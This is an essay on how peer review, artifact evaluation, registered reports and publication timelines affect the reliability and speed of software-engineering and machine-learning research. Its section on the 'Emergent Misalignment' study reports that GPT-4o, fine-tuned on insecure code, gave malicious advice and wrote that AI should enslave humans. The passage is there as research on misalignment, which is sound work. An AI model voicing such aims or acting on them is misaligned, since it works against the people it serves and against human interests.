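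The track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. Requiring substance and a professional tone would help, but reviewers would still have to decide which disputes matter. If they favoured critiques of influential papers, as the proposal recommends, errors in obscure papers would remain. Favouring influential papers may still be sensible when effort is scarce, because more people rely on them.

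A refutation can be wrong too. One team reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of exchange between authors and reviewers to catch such mistakes. That would be slower than ordinary conference review, but a refutation rarely has to appear by a particular date.

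Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025.

#### What journals can do

A journal's editors stay in their posts after an article appears, and they can publish a correction, print a critical comment or retract the article without the authors' consent. If a critic discovered that 200 of the 500 bug fixes were in the training data for the coding agent's model, a journal editor could ask the authors for an explanation and attach a notice to the article. At a machine-learning conference, the critic would usually have to either persuade the authors to act or publish the finding elsewhere.

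Schaeffer and colleagues give no figures on how often journals use these powers. Several of the flawed papers they discuss appeared in journals or drew on work that did. For example, researchers claimed in a 2018 Nature article that patterns resembling those in the mammalian brain emerged naturally in a neural network trained to keep track of its position. Schaeffer and others later argued in separate papers that the researchers had built the patterns in through their design choices. The four civil-war studies with data leakage also appeared in leading journals.

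Journals have also published invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, could confirm 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, in 14 papers. Most were in conference proceedings, but at least one was in the journal ACM Transactions on Computing Education. The journal's editors can correct the record if someone reports the error and they decide to act.

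## Whether accepted software-engineering results hold up

When Prechelt and colleagues asked ICSE authors and reviewers what peer review is for, the most common answer was to ensure that research is valid. Software-engineering reviewers, like those in machine learning, seldom have time to repeat an experiment, so the field has added other checks. Separate committees test authors' code, written standards list what reviewers should look for, authors describe the weaknesses of their own studies, and some venues review study plans before the work begins.

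### Artifact evaluation

FSE introduced artifact evaluation in 2011, and ICSE and ASE later adopted it. At FSE 2021, authors could submit an artifact after the conference had accepted their paper, and the artifact committee awarded badges to artifacts that met its criteria. A broken artifact could therefore prevent a paper from earning a badge, but it did not affect the paper's acceptance.

Beyer and Winter (2025), in *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results*, describe the usual steps. Reviewers first check within a few days that the artifact starts at all, a stage known as "kicking the tires", so that authors can fix installation problems. A full review and at least a week of discussion follow. Beyer and Winter recommend three reviewers for each artifact and three artifacts for each reviewer, which means that a conference needs about as many reviewers as it has artifacts. The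 badges follow ACM's definitions:

| Badge | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is public and has a permanent identifier, in an archive that will keep it for at least ten years |
| Functional | The artifact has documentation, matches the paper, is complete and runs |
| Reusable | The artifact is functional, and others can easily build on it |
| Results Reproduced | Another team has confirmed the results with the authors' artifact |
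| Results Replicated | Another team has confirmed the results with artifacts of its own |

ACM has swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, badges issued after 15 May 2020 follow the current definitions, so "replicated" on an older badge means what "reproduced" means today.

The "available" badge is a reliable sign that an artifact can still be accessed. In data that Beyer and Winter present, links to artifacts still worked for 740 of 743 papers with the badge (99.6 percent) and for 1,463 of 1,621 papers without it (90.3 percent). GitHub, where many researchers keep their code, does not qualify as a permanent archive. Beyer and Winter also report that papers with evaluated artifacts do not receive more citations, so authors get little reward other than the badge for the extra work.

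### Written standards and threats to validity

Software engineers have written guidelines for particular kinds of study, such as controlled experiments, and a general set called the SIGSOFT Empirical Standards, named after ACM's special interest group on software engineering. These give authors and reviewers a shared list of what a study should contain, which can stop a reviewer from demanding a control group in an interview study, for example. They help less when a study includes every step on the list but the authors made a mistake in one of them.

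Most empirical papers also have a section on threats to validity, where authors explain what could make their conclusions wrong. A threat to internal validity is something other than the supposed cause that might have produced the result. A threat to external validity is a reason the result might not apply elsewhere, such as all the projects studied being open source. Authors can only list the threats they have thought of, and they have some reason to leave out the worst. Evertz and colleagues examined 72 papers on security and software engineering and found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. Only 15.7 percent of these pitfalls were discussed in the papers, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025).

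### Registered reports at MSR

Registered reports are meant to catch a faulty design while researchers can still change it. The MSR conference runs them with the journal Empirical Software Engineering. Under MSR 2026's *Call for Registered Reports*, authors submitted a plan of up to six pages in November 2025, and four members of a special committee reviewed it. Authors could revise the plan once and learned the decision around the start of February. They then had to post the approved plan in a public archive, carry out the study and submit a full paper to the journal by late September. Three committee members then review the paper, partly by comparing it with the plan.

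The best result at the first stage is an in-principle acceptance, which means the reviewers consider the method sound and the outcome interesting whether or not it supports the hypothesis. If the authors keep to the plan, or justify any changes, the journal is "likely" to publish the study, though it may still ask for revisions. Researchers therefore have less reason to hide a negative result, or to invent a hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as their original one.

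MSR 2026 offered in-principle acceptance only for confirmatory studies, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance. It classed a proposal for a new automated tool as exploratory, because reviewers cannot tell from a plan whether the tool will beat existing ones. The imagined team with the coding agent could therefore get only a "continuity acceptance", which means that the reviewers approve of the initial plan and the organisers will try to assign the same reviewers to the finished paper. The journal does not promise to publish it, so the decision on a paper about a new tool can still depend on the results.

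### A study of programming languages and bugs

One well-known study passed both conference and journal review despite serious errors in its data. At FSE in 2014, Baishakhi Ray and three colleagues asked whether programs in some languages have more bugs than programs in others. They collected 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages, with about 1.5 million commits (recorded changes to a project's files). They counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error".

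Larger and busier projects naturally have more bug fixes, so the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for this:

log(expected bug fixes) = a + b₁ log(commits) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + language effect

A language effect of zero means an average number of bug fixes. The effect for C++ was 0.23, which multiplies the expected number by e^0.23, or 1.26. The effect for Clojure was −0.29. A project with four bug fixes in an average language would have about five in C++ and three in Clojure.

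Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average. The researchers warned that the effects were small and that they had found associations, not causes. But Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, counted 26 citations that treated language as a cause of bugs and only four that described an association. Two of the 26 were by members of the original team.

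#### Republication and reanalysis

Communications of the ACM republished the study as a research highlight in October 2017. Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, say it went through several rounds of review there. The new version corrected an inconsistent use of logarithms and a mistake about TypeScript. GitHub's software had classified any file ending in ".ts" as TypeScript, but some of these files contained translations of a program's menus and messages. Ray and colleagues had noticed this soon after the conference, corrected the copies on their websites and told FSE's program chairs.

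Jan Vitek, one of the critics, told the blog Shape of Code (2019) that they did the reanalysis because people were starting to cite the conclusions widely. They asked for the data in November 2017 and received some of it in December. Their paper appeared in the journal ACM Transactions on Programming Languages and Systems (TOPLAS) in October 2019, nearly five years after the original, and they presented it that month at the SPLASH 2019 conference.

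The most damaging error was in the keyword search, which also matched parts of words. A commit that added "infix operators" counted as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix". Berger and colleagues had ten professional developers check 400 commits, with three developers judging each one. They found that 36 percent of the commits labeled as bug fixes were mislabeled, and that 11 percent of the other commits were actually bug fixes.

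The study also had many smaller errors. About 2 percent of the commits were duplicates, partly because the data included 18 projects related to Bitcoin, many of which had copied its code. The data also lacked 106,000 commits, including 80 percent of those in Perl. The study counted V8, Google's software for running JavaScript, as a JavaScript project, although its developers wrote it mostly in C++. Most of V8's JavaScript commits were tests for bugs in the C++ code.

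#### Which associations survived

The reanalysis also addressed the problem of running many statistical tests at once. If none of the languages had any effect, 16 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still have a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of producing at least one false positive. The critics tried two corrections. The milder one limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The stricter one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

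In the final step, they repeated the analysis 100,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of projects and randomly changing the number of bug fixes to reflect the labelling errors. They applied the Bonferroni correction to these results. The table shows which languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average at each stage.

| Language | FSE, 2014 | Communications of the ACM, 2017 | Cleaned data, milder correction | Final reanalysis |
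|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | More | More | More | More |
| Clojure | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Haskell | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Ruby | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| C | More | More | More | – |
| Objective-C | More | More | More | – |
| Scala | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | – |
| PHP | More | More | – | – |
| Python | More | More | – | – |
| JavaScript | More | – | – | – |
| TypeScript | Fewer | – | Excluded | Excluded |
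| Significant languages | 11 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Even the four surviving associations may not mean much. C++ and Clojure were at opposite extremes, but the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for individual projects in the two languages overlapped substantially. The final step also assumed that labelling errors were spread evenly across languages, which Berger and colleagues admit may be wrong. In one PHP project, 80 percent of the supposed bug fixes were mislabelled, compared with 10 percent in another project they checked.

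#### The original authors' reply

Ray and colleagues replied in November 2019 that the critics had largely confirmed their results. Seven of the nine associations from 2017 had survived the milder correction, and Ray and colleagues considered the Bonferroni correction far too strict. They also objected that the critics had mainly used the older conference version for comparison. They pointed out that both sides had concluded that the effects were small and might not exist.

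They also disputed the 36 percent error rate. They looked at 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected as bug fixes and judged that ten were bug fixes, one was not and one was debatable. They complained that the critics had not said whether the developers saw the code or only the commit messages.

In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied that they had asked for the data behind the 2017 version and that nobody had told them they were getting the older data. They argued that the four remaining languages support no general lesson about language design, because Haskell checks types before a program runs, Clojure does not, and Ruby is not primarily a functional language.

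Ray and colleagues' argument about the choice of correction is reasonable, and that choice accounts for part of the fall from seven languages to four. But the count of seven depends on treating every labelled commit as a real bug fix. They checked only 12 commits, too few to settle the error rate, and they were judging their own labels. If the developers were even roughly right, the original data could not reliably detect effects this small.

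#### Why correction took five years

Better access to the data would probably have exposed the labelling error sooner. Wayne, in *This is How Science Happens*, blames the delay on the original data not being public. Wayne openly sides with the critics, but the explanation is plausible, because a reader could have found "infix" among the bug fixes by looking through a few dozen commits. The original paper did list its use of keywords as a threat to validity, but this did not show how many labels were wrong.

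The labelling error remained after the study went through a second review, at the journal Communications of the ACM. The critics needed more than six months to recreate and check the work, far longer than journals require of referees. A journal did publish their detailed reanalysis.

Artifact evaluation might not have caught the error either. When the critics repeated the first analysis on the data they received, they found ten of the eleven associations. A committee that ran a complete version of the scripts could therefore have got close to the published numbers and awarded a badge.

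### Studies that use commercial language models

Studies of language models have an additional problem because the company that runs a model can change or withdraw it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce results from ICSE and ASE 2024. They started with 78 papers from ICSE and added seven from ASE, chosen for their artifact badges.

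| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Also seemed to have a complete artifact | 18 |
| Artifact was complete enough to run, after repairs | 5 |
| All results matched | 0 |
| Most results matched | 2 |

Most attempts to reproduce results failed before the language model could affect the outcome. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had artifacts too incomplete to recover. Among the 18 promising papers, the most common problems were missing files and unspecified versions of other software. Withdrawn models caused difficulties in five.

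For the five that worked, the researchers ran each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. They checked whether the published figure fell within the middle 95 percent of their results. One ICSE paper reported that language models correctly translated 79.9 percent of a set of Python programs into other languages. In 15 new runs, the range was 45.6 to 55.3 percent. Another paper proposed a way to improve a model's summaries of code. In the new runs, the method still helped slightly with Java, but with Python and PHP it did worse than the simpler method it was supposed to improve.

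The original figures may still have been right despite these differences. The artifact for the translation study did not specify which version of GPT-4 to use, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They may also have used a later version of the model in the summary study. But if a method stops working when a company updates its model, readers need to know that its benefit may be temporary.

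The count of zero full matches also makes the results look worse than they were. For a paper on reading software logs, 25 of the 32 published values fell within the new range, and the others were close. Even if nothing had changed since publication, each value would have a 5 percent chance of falling outside the range. If the values were independent, all 32 would match only 0.95³², or 19 percent, of the time. But a wide range makes it easier for a published value to match. In a study of security flaws in code, one measure of precision varied between 50 and 82 percent from run to run, so the published 75.2 percent counted as a match.

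Angermeir and colleagues did not contact the original authors, whose help might have made some of the other artifacts usable. The 64 OpenAI studies they could not run may still be correct, but readers have no practical way to check them by rerunning the authors' code.

### What badges do and don't show

Angermeir and colleagues also found that half of the artifacts with a "reusable" badge did not meet ACM's requirements about a year later. Some were incomplete and others did not run. Most of the artifacts they looked at had not changed since the conferences, so reviewers may have overlooked missing files, or the artifacts may have stopped working because other software had changed.

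Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, studied a larger set of 640 papers from 2020 to 2025. They looked for obstacles to reproduction, such as missing code or unclear licences, and found none in only 13.3 percent of the papers. They did not rerun the experiments, so these are warning signs and not failed reproductions. Their counts for 2025, when all the papers came from leading conferences, make it possible to compare papers with and without badges:

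| Obstacle | 34 papers with a badge | 135 papers without one |
|---|---|---|
| Code missing, incomplete or not runnable | 21% | 34% |
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 18% | 46% |
| Versions of software, data or models not specified | 50% | 39% |

Papers with badges did better on code and access, though this may be because careful authors are more likely to apply for badges. They were no better at specifying software versions. Leaving versions unspecified does little harm when a reviewer tests an artifact, because the latest software probably still works with it, but it can make the artifact useless a year later.

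An "available" badge is good evidence that readers will be able to find the files. A "functional" or "reusable" badge means reviewers judged the artifact usable at the time. None of these badges means that the data were accurate or the conclusions justified. Only the two badges for validated results require another team to confirm the findings, and none of the 18 badged papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had one of these.

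### The 2025 guidelines for language-model studies

Baltes and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers, responded to these problems with eight guidelines, which they last revised in June 2026. Each guideline separates what researchers must do from what they should do, depending on the type of study, and includes advice for reviewers. Researchers should:

1. declare how they used language models;
2. report the exact version and settings of each model;
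3. describe the prompts and the rest of the system;
4. publish logs of what the system did;
5. choose suitable benchmarks, measures and methods for comparison;
6. include an open model;
7. compare the model's output with human judgement;
8. explain the study's limitations.

For the imagined team, this would mean naming the exact model inside its coding agent, publishing the agent's instructions and a log of each attempted repair, and running the same tests with an open model. Anyone with a copy of the open model could repeat that part of the experiment after the company withdrew the commercial one. The instructions matter because, as Baltes and colleagues note, changing only a prompt's format can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

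There is not yet good evidence that following such rules makes results easier to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between reproducibility and practices such as naming the exact model version, but with only five working artifacts they could hardly have detected one. The guidelines also mostly cover reporting, so a team could follow them closely and still use bug reports from the model's training data.

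### The proposal to abolish the "ICSE paper"

In *On the Abolition of the “ICSE Paper”*, Fabio Massacci and Winnie Mbaka argue that software-engineering researchers should no longer propose an idea and test it in the same paper. In the first year, they would submit a registered proposal with their research question, method and plan for analysing the results. From the following year, anyone could carry out the plan and submit a shorter results report. Both would be part of the conference's main programme.

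Under MSR's scheme, only the original authors can submit the full paper, but Massacci and Mbaka want several teams to test the same proposal so that replication becomes a normal part of publishing. They expect most ideas to disappoint when somebody else tests them. To protect results reports from reviewers who dislike the method, they also want the chair to remove any reviewer who asks to change an approved plan.

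Their evidence that researchers want such a change is weak. They drew it mainly from anonymous comments in a survey about the field's future, which they searched for terms such as "novel" and "replic". People happy with the present system would be less likely to use those terms. Still, the lack of credit for replication is a problem.

The scheme would probably take a lot of reviewers' time and research money. If ICSE accepted 321 proposals, as many as the papers it accepted for 2026, and each led to two results reports, reviewers would have to assess 642 reports on top of the next year's proposals. Several teams would have to pay for similar experiments. Teams would probably choose the most famous proposals and leave others untested, so ICSE would publish some ideas with little or no evidence that they work. Results would also arrive at least a year after the idea, by which time a company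 might have withdrawn the model named in the plan.

Teams that follow a fixed plan can also repeat its mistakes. If the study of programming languages had begun as a registered proposal, reviewers might have asked for a check of the keyword search. If they had not, every team that followed the plan would have counted "infix" as a bug fix, and their agreement would have made the result look more reliable. The ban on changing the plan would have kept reviewers from correcting the mistake.

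### What a comparison with machine learning would need

Siddiq and colleagues compared the rules of software-engineering and machine-learning venues, but not the results published there. In late 2025, ICSE, FSE and ASE had artifact committees and badges, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR relied on checklists. Journals were less strict than the leading software-engineering conferences. TOSEM offered an optional artifact review with badges, and TSE only encouraged authors to share their artifacts.

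The available reproduction rates do not show whether results hold up better in software engineering or in machine learning. Raff's 63.5 percent for machine learning is not comparable with Angermeir and colleagues' zero out of five for software engineering. The software-engineering papers depended on commercial models that might have changed, only Raff had help from original authors, and the two studies defined success differently.

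A fair comparison could use papers on a subject that both fields publish on, such as language models that write code. Researchers would draw a random sample from the same year's ICSE, FSE, ASE, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, including papers without artifacts. One team would try to reproduce every paper, with the same budget and the same rule about contacting authors. It would decide in advance what counted as success, and record separately whether the code ran, whether the numbers matched and whether the main conclusion held. Adding papers from TSE, TOSEM, JMLR and TMLR would also allow a comparison between conferences and journals.

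The team would need about 100 papers from each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 40 percent, and nearly 400 from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 50 percent. At $500 a paper, even the smaller study could cost $100,000 in language-model fees, before salaries. The team would also have to inspect samples of the data by hand, because a study's numbers can all match even when its data is mislabelled.

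## What a slower channel costs when AI systems change within months

A company may replace a language model while reviewers are still reading papers about it. How much this matters depends on how long the journal or conference takes to review a paper, and on whether the paper's findings are still useful after the model is replaced.

### How long each channel takes

For its 2027 conference, ICLR set a deadline of 25 September 2026 and plans to announce decisions on 16 December, 82 days later. This is unusually quick even for ICLR, whose published 2026 schedule allowed 120 days, from 24 September 2025 to 22 January 2026.

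Authors in the first of ICSE's two submission cycles for 2026 waited much longer. They submitted by 14 March 2025 and received a first decision on 20 June. Those asked to revise their papers returned them by 18 July and got a final decision on 17 October. The conference opened on 12 April 2026, 13 months after the deadline. For a paper accepted in June, about three quarters of that time (296 of 394 days) came after acceptance, so faster reviewing could have done little to bring the talk forward.

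Reviewers took 91 days over the first cycle's revised papers, about as long as they had taken over the originals. The revisions arrived on the same day as the second cycle's new submissions, and decisions on both went out on the same day. Reviewers took only 35 days over the second cycle's revisions, with no new submissions to read at the same time.

Journals have no such calendar, and their average review times can understate how long a paper takes. According to Menzies and colleagues, TOSEM handled around 2,000 submissions in 2025, taking 67 days each on average, but a revised paper counts as another submission. A paper with one major revision therefore goes through two rounds of review. If its authors take 4 to 12 weeks over the changes, as IEEE's schedules typically allow, the whole process lasts about five to seven months.

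*Information and Software Technology*, another of the field's journals, takes about eight months from submission to publication, according to an undated Researcher.Life profile. 21 percent of its papers appear within six months, and 38 percent take more than nine. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) places computer science among the slower fields and attributes much of the delay at journals in general to overhead, such as finding referees and waiting in the production queue.

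TMLR avoids some of this by giving reviewers one paper at a time and two weeks to read it, or four if it is long. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of about nine weeks for the final decision. According to Cho and colleagues, conference-length papers took a median of 97 days in 2024, six days longer than the year before, and longer papers took 113. Editors complained that responsive reviewers were hard to find. At JMLR, the older journal, authors waited a median of more than 200 days in 2021 just for the first reviews and a recommendation, though its papers tend to be much longer.

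| Channel | First decision | Decision after a revision | Talk or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 120 days | No revision round | Talk after 7 months |
| ICLR 2027 (planned) | 82 days | No revision round | Talk in 2027 |
| ICSE 2026, first cycle | 98 days | 217 days | Talk after 13 months |
| ICSE 2026, second cycle | 91 days | 154 days | Talk after 9 months |
| ICSE 2027 | 112 days | Just under 6 months | Talk after 10 months |
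| TMLR, 2024 median | – | 97 days, including changes during discussion | Published once the editor approves the final version |
| TOSEM, 2025 average | 67 days | About 5 to 7 months (estimate) | – |
| Information and Software Technology | – | – | Published after about 8 months |

### Why ICSE went back to one deadline

ICSE introduced a second submission cycle for its 2024 conference so that authors could choose among ICSE, FSE and ASE deadlines spread over the year. In September 2025, its steering committee decided to drop the spring deadline from 2027 onwards. ICSE's *News from the SC* (2025) lists the 13-month wait as one of several reasons. Reviewers who served in both cycles found the work demanding, and the spring cycle drew papers and reviewers away from conferences such as ASE. ICSE was also the only one of the three conferences with two cycles, and authors could find the process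 confusing.

Authors evidently liked the spring deadline, though. First-cycle submissions rose from 504 for ICSE 2025 to 654 for ICSE 2026 (660 in the conference's later count). At a public meeting during ICSE 2025, one participant said, "I like it as an author but not as a reviewer. So very split." The committee couldn't reach a consensus either, so it held an online vote. A "small majority" decided the matter, and the committee did not publish the count.

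The reform helps reviewers more than it helps authors in a hurry. A team that finished a paper in mid-March 2025 could submit it at once and have a first decision in three months. A team that finished in mid-March 2026 had to wait until 30 June to submit and until 20 October for a first decision. If ICSE accepts the paper, the team will present it on or after 25 April 2027, again 13 months after finishing it. The wait now comes before the submission deadline, so the conference's statistics no longer include it. The team could have submitted to ASE in the spring instead, which would have reduced ICSE's load, as the committee seems to have wanted.

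### What a rejection adds

All these durations are for papers accepted on the first attempt. If a paper has the same chance p of acceptance each time, it needs 1/p attempts on average, and its chance of still being unaccepted after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 50 percent, a paper needs two attempts on average, and one paper in eight is still unaccepted after three.

The calendar of the machine-learning conferences turns these attempts into months. A team that submitted to ICLR 2025 and kept going after each rejection would have met the following dates:

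| Attempt | Deadline | Decision | Months since first deadline | Share of papers accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 1 October 2024 | 22 January 2025 | 3.7 | 50% |
| ICML 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 7.0 | 75% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 11.6 | 87.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 15.7 | 93.8% |

If the same calendar repeats each year and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, a paper takes about seven and a half months on average to be accepted, twice as long as one accepted on its first attempt. In the noise model of the NeurIPS experiments, only a paper better than roughly four fifths of submissions has odds that good. At ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 27.4 percent, 38 percent of papers would still be unaccepted after three attempts.

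Real papers do not have a constant chance of acceptance, because authors improve them and weak papers fail repeatedly. The odds can also worsen over time in a fast-moving subject. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* that a rejected paper often no longer seems new enough at the next conference, partly because newer work has overtaken the results it was meant to beat. Authors also have little time for revisions. In the table, the next deadline comes 6 to 14 days after each rejection, which is enough time to rewrite an introduction but hardly enough to repeat an experiment.

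Publishing in a journal after one major revision therefore takes about as long as publishing at a conference after one rejection, and the authors don't face a new set of reviewers. But journals reject papers too, and resubmitting a rejected paper starts the review process again. On SciRev, a website where researchers report their experiences with journals, one author reports that the Journal of Systems and Software accepted a manuscript in 2026 after 14.6 weeks, not counting two earlier attempts that the same journal had rejected. Another SciRev report describes a first-round rejection by EMSE after 14.6 weeks, although the author called the feedback "gold standard".

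A yearly deadline delays authors much more if they will submit to only one conference. ICSE strongly discouraged authors rejected in June 2025 from resubmitting in its July cycle. Their next normal deadline was 30 June 2026, so the first decision on a resubmission would come 19 months after the original submission.

A preprint spares other researchers these delays, but the team still has to wait for the acceptance that a thesis committee, employer or funder may want to see.

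### Findings that expire and findings that last

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on only 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. If the original result had first become public in a talk 13 months after submission, it would have badly misled the audience about what current agents could do.

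The 2.5 percent figure is still correct for the agents of October 2025, but a company deciding whether to give work to an agent today can't use it. The benchmark has stayed useful longer than its first results, since Anthropic could use it to test a model that did not exist when Mazeika and colleagues designed it.

The imagined paper on a coding agent contains both kinds of finding. Its main result, the agent's lead over its best rival, may be obsolete before the team presents it at ICSE. Suppose the team also showed that the agent did much worse on bugs reported after its model's training ended. That warning would apply to testing any coding agent and would be just as useful a year later. A team that expects a long review could reasonably build the paper around the second result and use the scores as an illustration.

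A technique that makes up for a weakness in current models may become useless when a new model no longer has that weakness. This may have happened to the code summarisation method that Angermeir and colleagues reran. Readers can expect a technique to outlast the models it was tested on only if the study tested it on several, preferably of different ages.

Menzies and colleagues want software engineering to treat slow and fast research differently. In slow research, which they call "cathedral" science, they would judge job candidates on their three most significant publications, and a doctoral thesis might contain only one very thorough paper. Fast research, or "bazaar" science, covers quick tool development and snapshots of current practice. They think long review cycles stifle this work, and that it slows down review for everyone else. They would publish short summaries and videos for practitioners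 without prior review and rely on practitioners' feedback for quality control. Users can quickly tell that a tool is awkward to use, but they are much less likely to discover that a test was contaminated, because they seldom see the training data.

TOSEM and TSE organised a workshop for ICSE 2026 where authors could present early ideas and later submit selected papers to a journal. This lets researchers discuss an idea while it is new and spend longer on the evidence.

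ICLR's leadership is also asking for slower work, even as the conference's decisions get faster. In the call for the 2027 conference, it suggests that experienced authors may now be able to finish the kind of project they did five years ago in half the time, and asks them for their "slow science" instead. If authors speed up, review takes a larger share of the total time. A project that takes six months and then waits four for a decision spends 40 percent of its time in review. If the work takes only three months, the share is 57 percent.

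### One safety finding in three channels

A discovery about the safety of language models shows what each channel can add when researchers use all of them. Betley, Tan and colleagues posted the preprint *Emergent Misalignment* on 24 February 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code and received code with a security hole, without any warning.

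The resulting model behaved badly far outside programming, giving malicious advice and writing that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against human interests or values, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, although the code was the same, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter.

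| Stage | Date | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 24 February 2025 | The finding itself and the control experiments, open to anyone who wanted to test them |
| ICML 2025 | Accepted 1 May, conference in mid-July 2025 | Reviewers' approval and a presentation to machine-learning researchers |
| Nature | 14 January 2026 | An extended article, with results from a newer model and a synthesis of later studies |

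Other researchers started work well before the conference. In June 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that training on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports had a similar effect, even in very small models. The same month, a team at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) that a pattern of activity inside the model controlled much of the bad behaviour, and that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse that behaviour. If everyone had waited for the July conference, this work would have started months later, while companies continued to fine-tune models without knowing about the risk.

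After submitting to ICML, the original team also added experiments on how misalignment develops during training and on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Base models could become misaligned too, so the effect does not depend on undoing earlier safety training. The Nature article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared nearly 11 months after the preprint. It reported that misaligned answers reached about 50 percent with GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released after the preprint came out.

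By then OpenAI had newer models, so the exact percentages for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had little practical value. The finding that narrow training can have broad effects had held up in tests on other models, by other teams and with other kinds of data. A reader in January 2026 had much better reasons to believe it than a reader in February 2025. But most of those reasons came from follow-up studies, which were public as preprints before the Nature article brought them together.

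This history favours preprints partly because the finding was right. A wrong one posted on the same day would have spread just as fast, and other teams might have wasted months on it. The case also shows that a slow channel does little harm when authors post a preprint first and others find it interesting enough to test. If a team had kept its results private until Nature published them, everyone else would have had to wait.

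### The proposal to break up the yearly conference

Chen and colleagues think yearly conferences are too slow for AI, regardless of how reviewers do their job. They cite studies suggesting that the capabilities of AI agents double about every seven months, and point out that a conference paper takes nearly that long to go from submission to presentation. Work can therefore be out of date by the time its authors present it.

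Chen and colleagues propose a "community-federated" conference with three parts. A consortium of academic societies would review papers all year and publish the accepted ones. Authors would then present at a regional meeting of their choice, organised by a university, a laboratory or students. Online talks, permanent digital poster halls and discussion channels would connect the regions. The paper gives the size of a regional meeting as 500 to 1,500 people in one passage and 50 to 200 in another. Replacing NeurIPS 2024, which had 13,307 attendees, would take between 9 and 27 meetings of the larger size, or between 67 and 266 of the smaller.

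The comparison of two seven-month periods is less persuasive than it looks, because a doubling in agents' capability would make scores for older agents out of date, but not proofs or well-designed experiments. Chen and colleagues discuss the gap between a paper's first appearance online and its presentation in general terms, but they don't measure it or count how many papers had become obsolete.

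Reviewing papers all year would save about three months, or less for the many teams that finish a paper only because a deadline is coming. The deadlines of the three large machine-learning conferences are about four months apart, so a team that finishes on a random day waits two months on average for the next one. TMLR's median time from submission to decision in 2024 was also 29 days shorter than NeurIPS's.

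TMLR's decision dates are less certain than a conference's. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* reports that the median wait after a paper's third review was 45 days, but a tenth of papers waited more than 72. Although TMLR reviews on a rolling basis, it stopped taking submissions from 2 December 2025 to 5 January 2026 to give its volunteers a holiday.

NeurIPS has adopted the geographical half of the idea by meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December 2026. It has spread both its own papers and its journal papers across the three cities. Chen and colleagues had already dismissed a similar arrangement for 2025 as a partial fix, because all the papers still go through one review round with one deadline. Meeting at several sites in the same month shortens some people's flights but doesn't let anyone hear about results earlier.

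Holding regional meetings throughout the year would shorten the wait between acceptance and presentation, though machine learning would gain less from this than software engineering. The wait was three months for papers ICLR accepted in January 2026 and almost ten months for papers ICSE accepted in June 2025.

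## Who sees the work and what outsiders take as proof

Interested readers may have had a paper for months before its ICSE talk. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of how many people a paper reaches, so researchers who compare conferences with journals usually count citations.

### Citations to conference and journal papers

Franceschet (2010), in *The role of conference publications in computer science*, found that journal papers had far more influence than conference papers, measured by citations. The study used Web of Science, a citation database, to examine ten popular topics, including security, data mining and neural networks. Conference papers made up 78 percent of the publications on these topics from 2005 and 2006, but by August 2009 they averaged only 0.71 citations each, compared with 5.41 for journal papers. Franceschet advised computer scientists to publish a few polished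 journal articles instead of many premature conference papers.

In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson used a different database, Microsoft Academic Search, to study 195,513 conference papers and 108,600 journal papers from 2007 to 2011. They separated strong venues from weak ones using grades that Australian academics had already assigned, from A* (the best) to C. The table shows average citations for papers of at least five pages.

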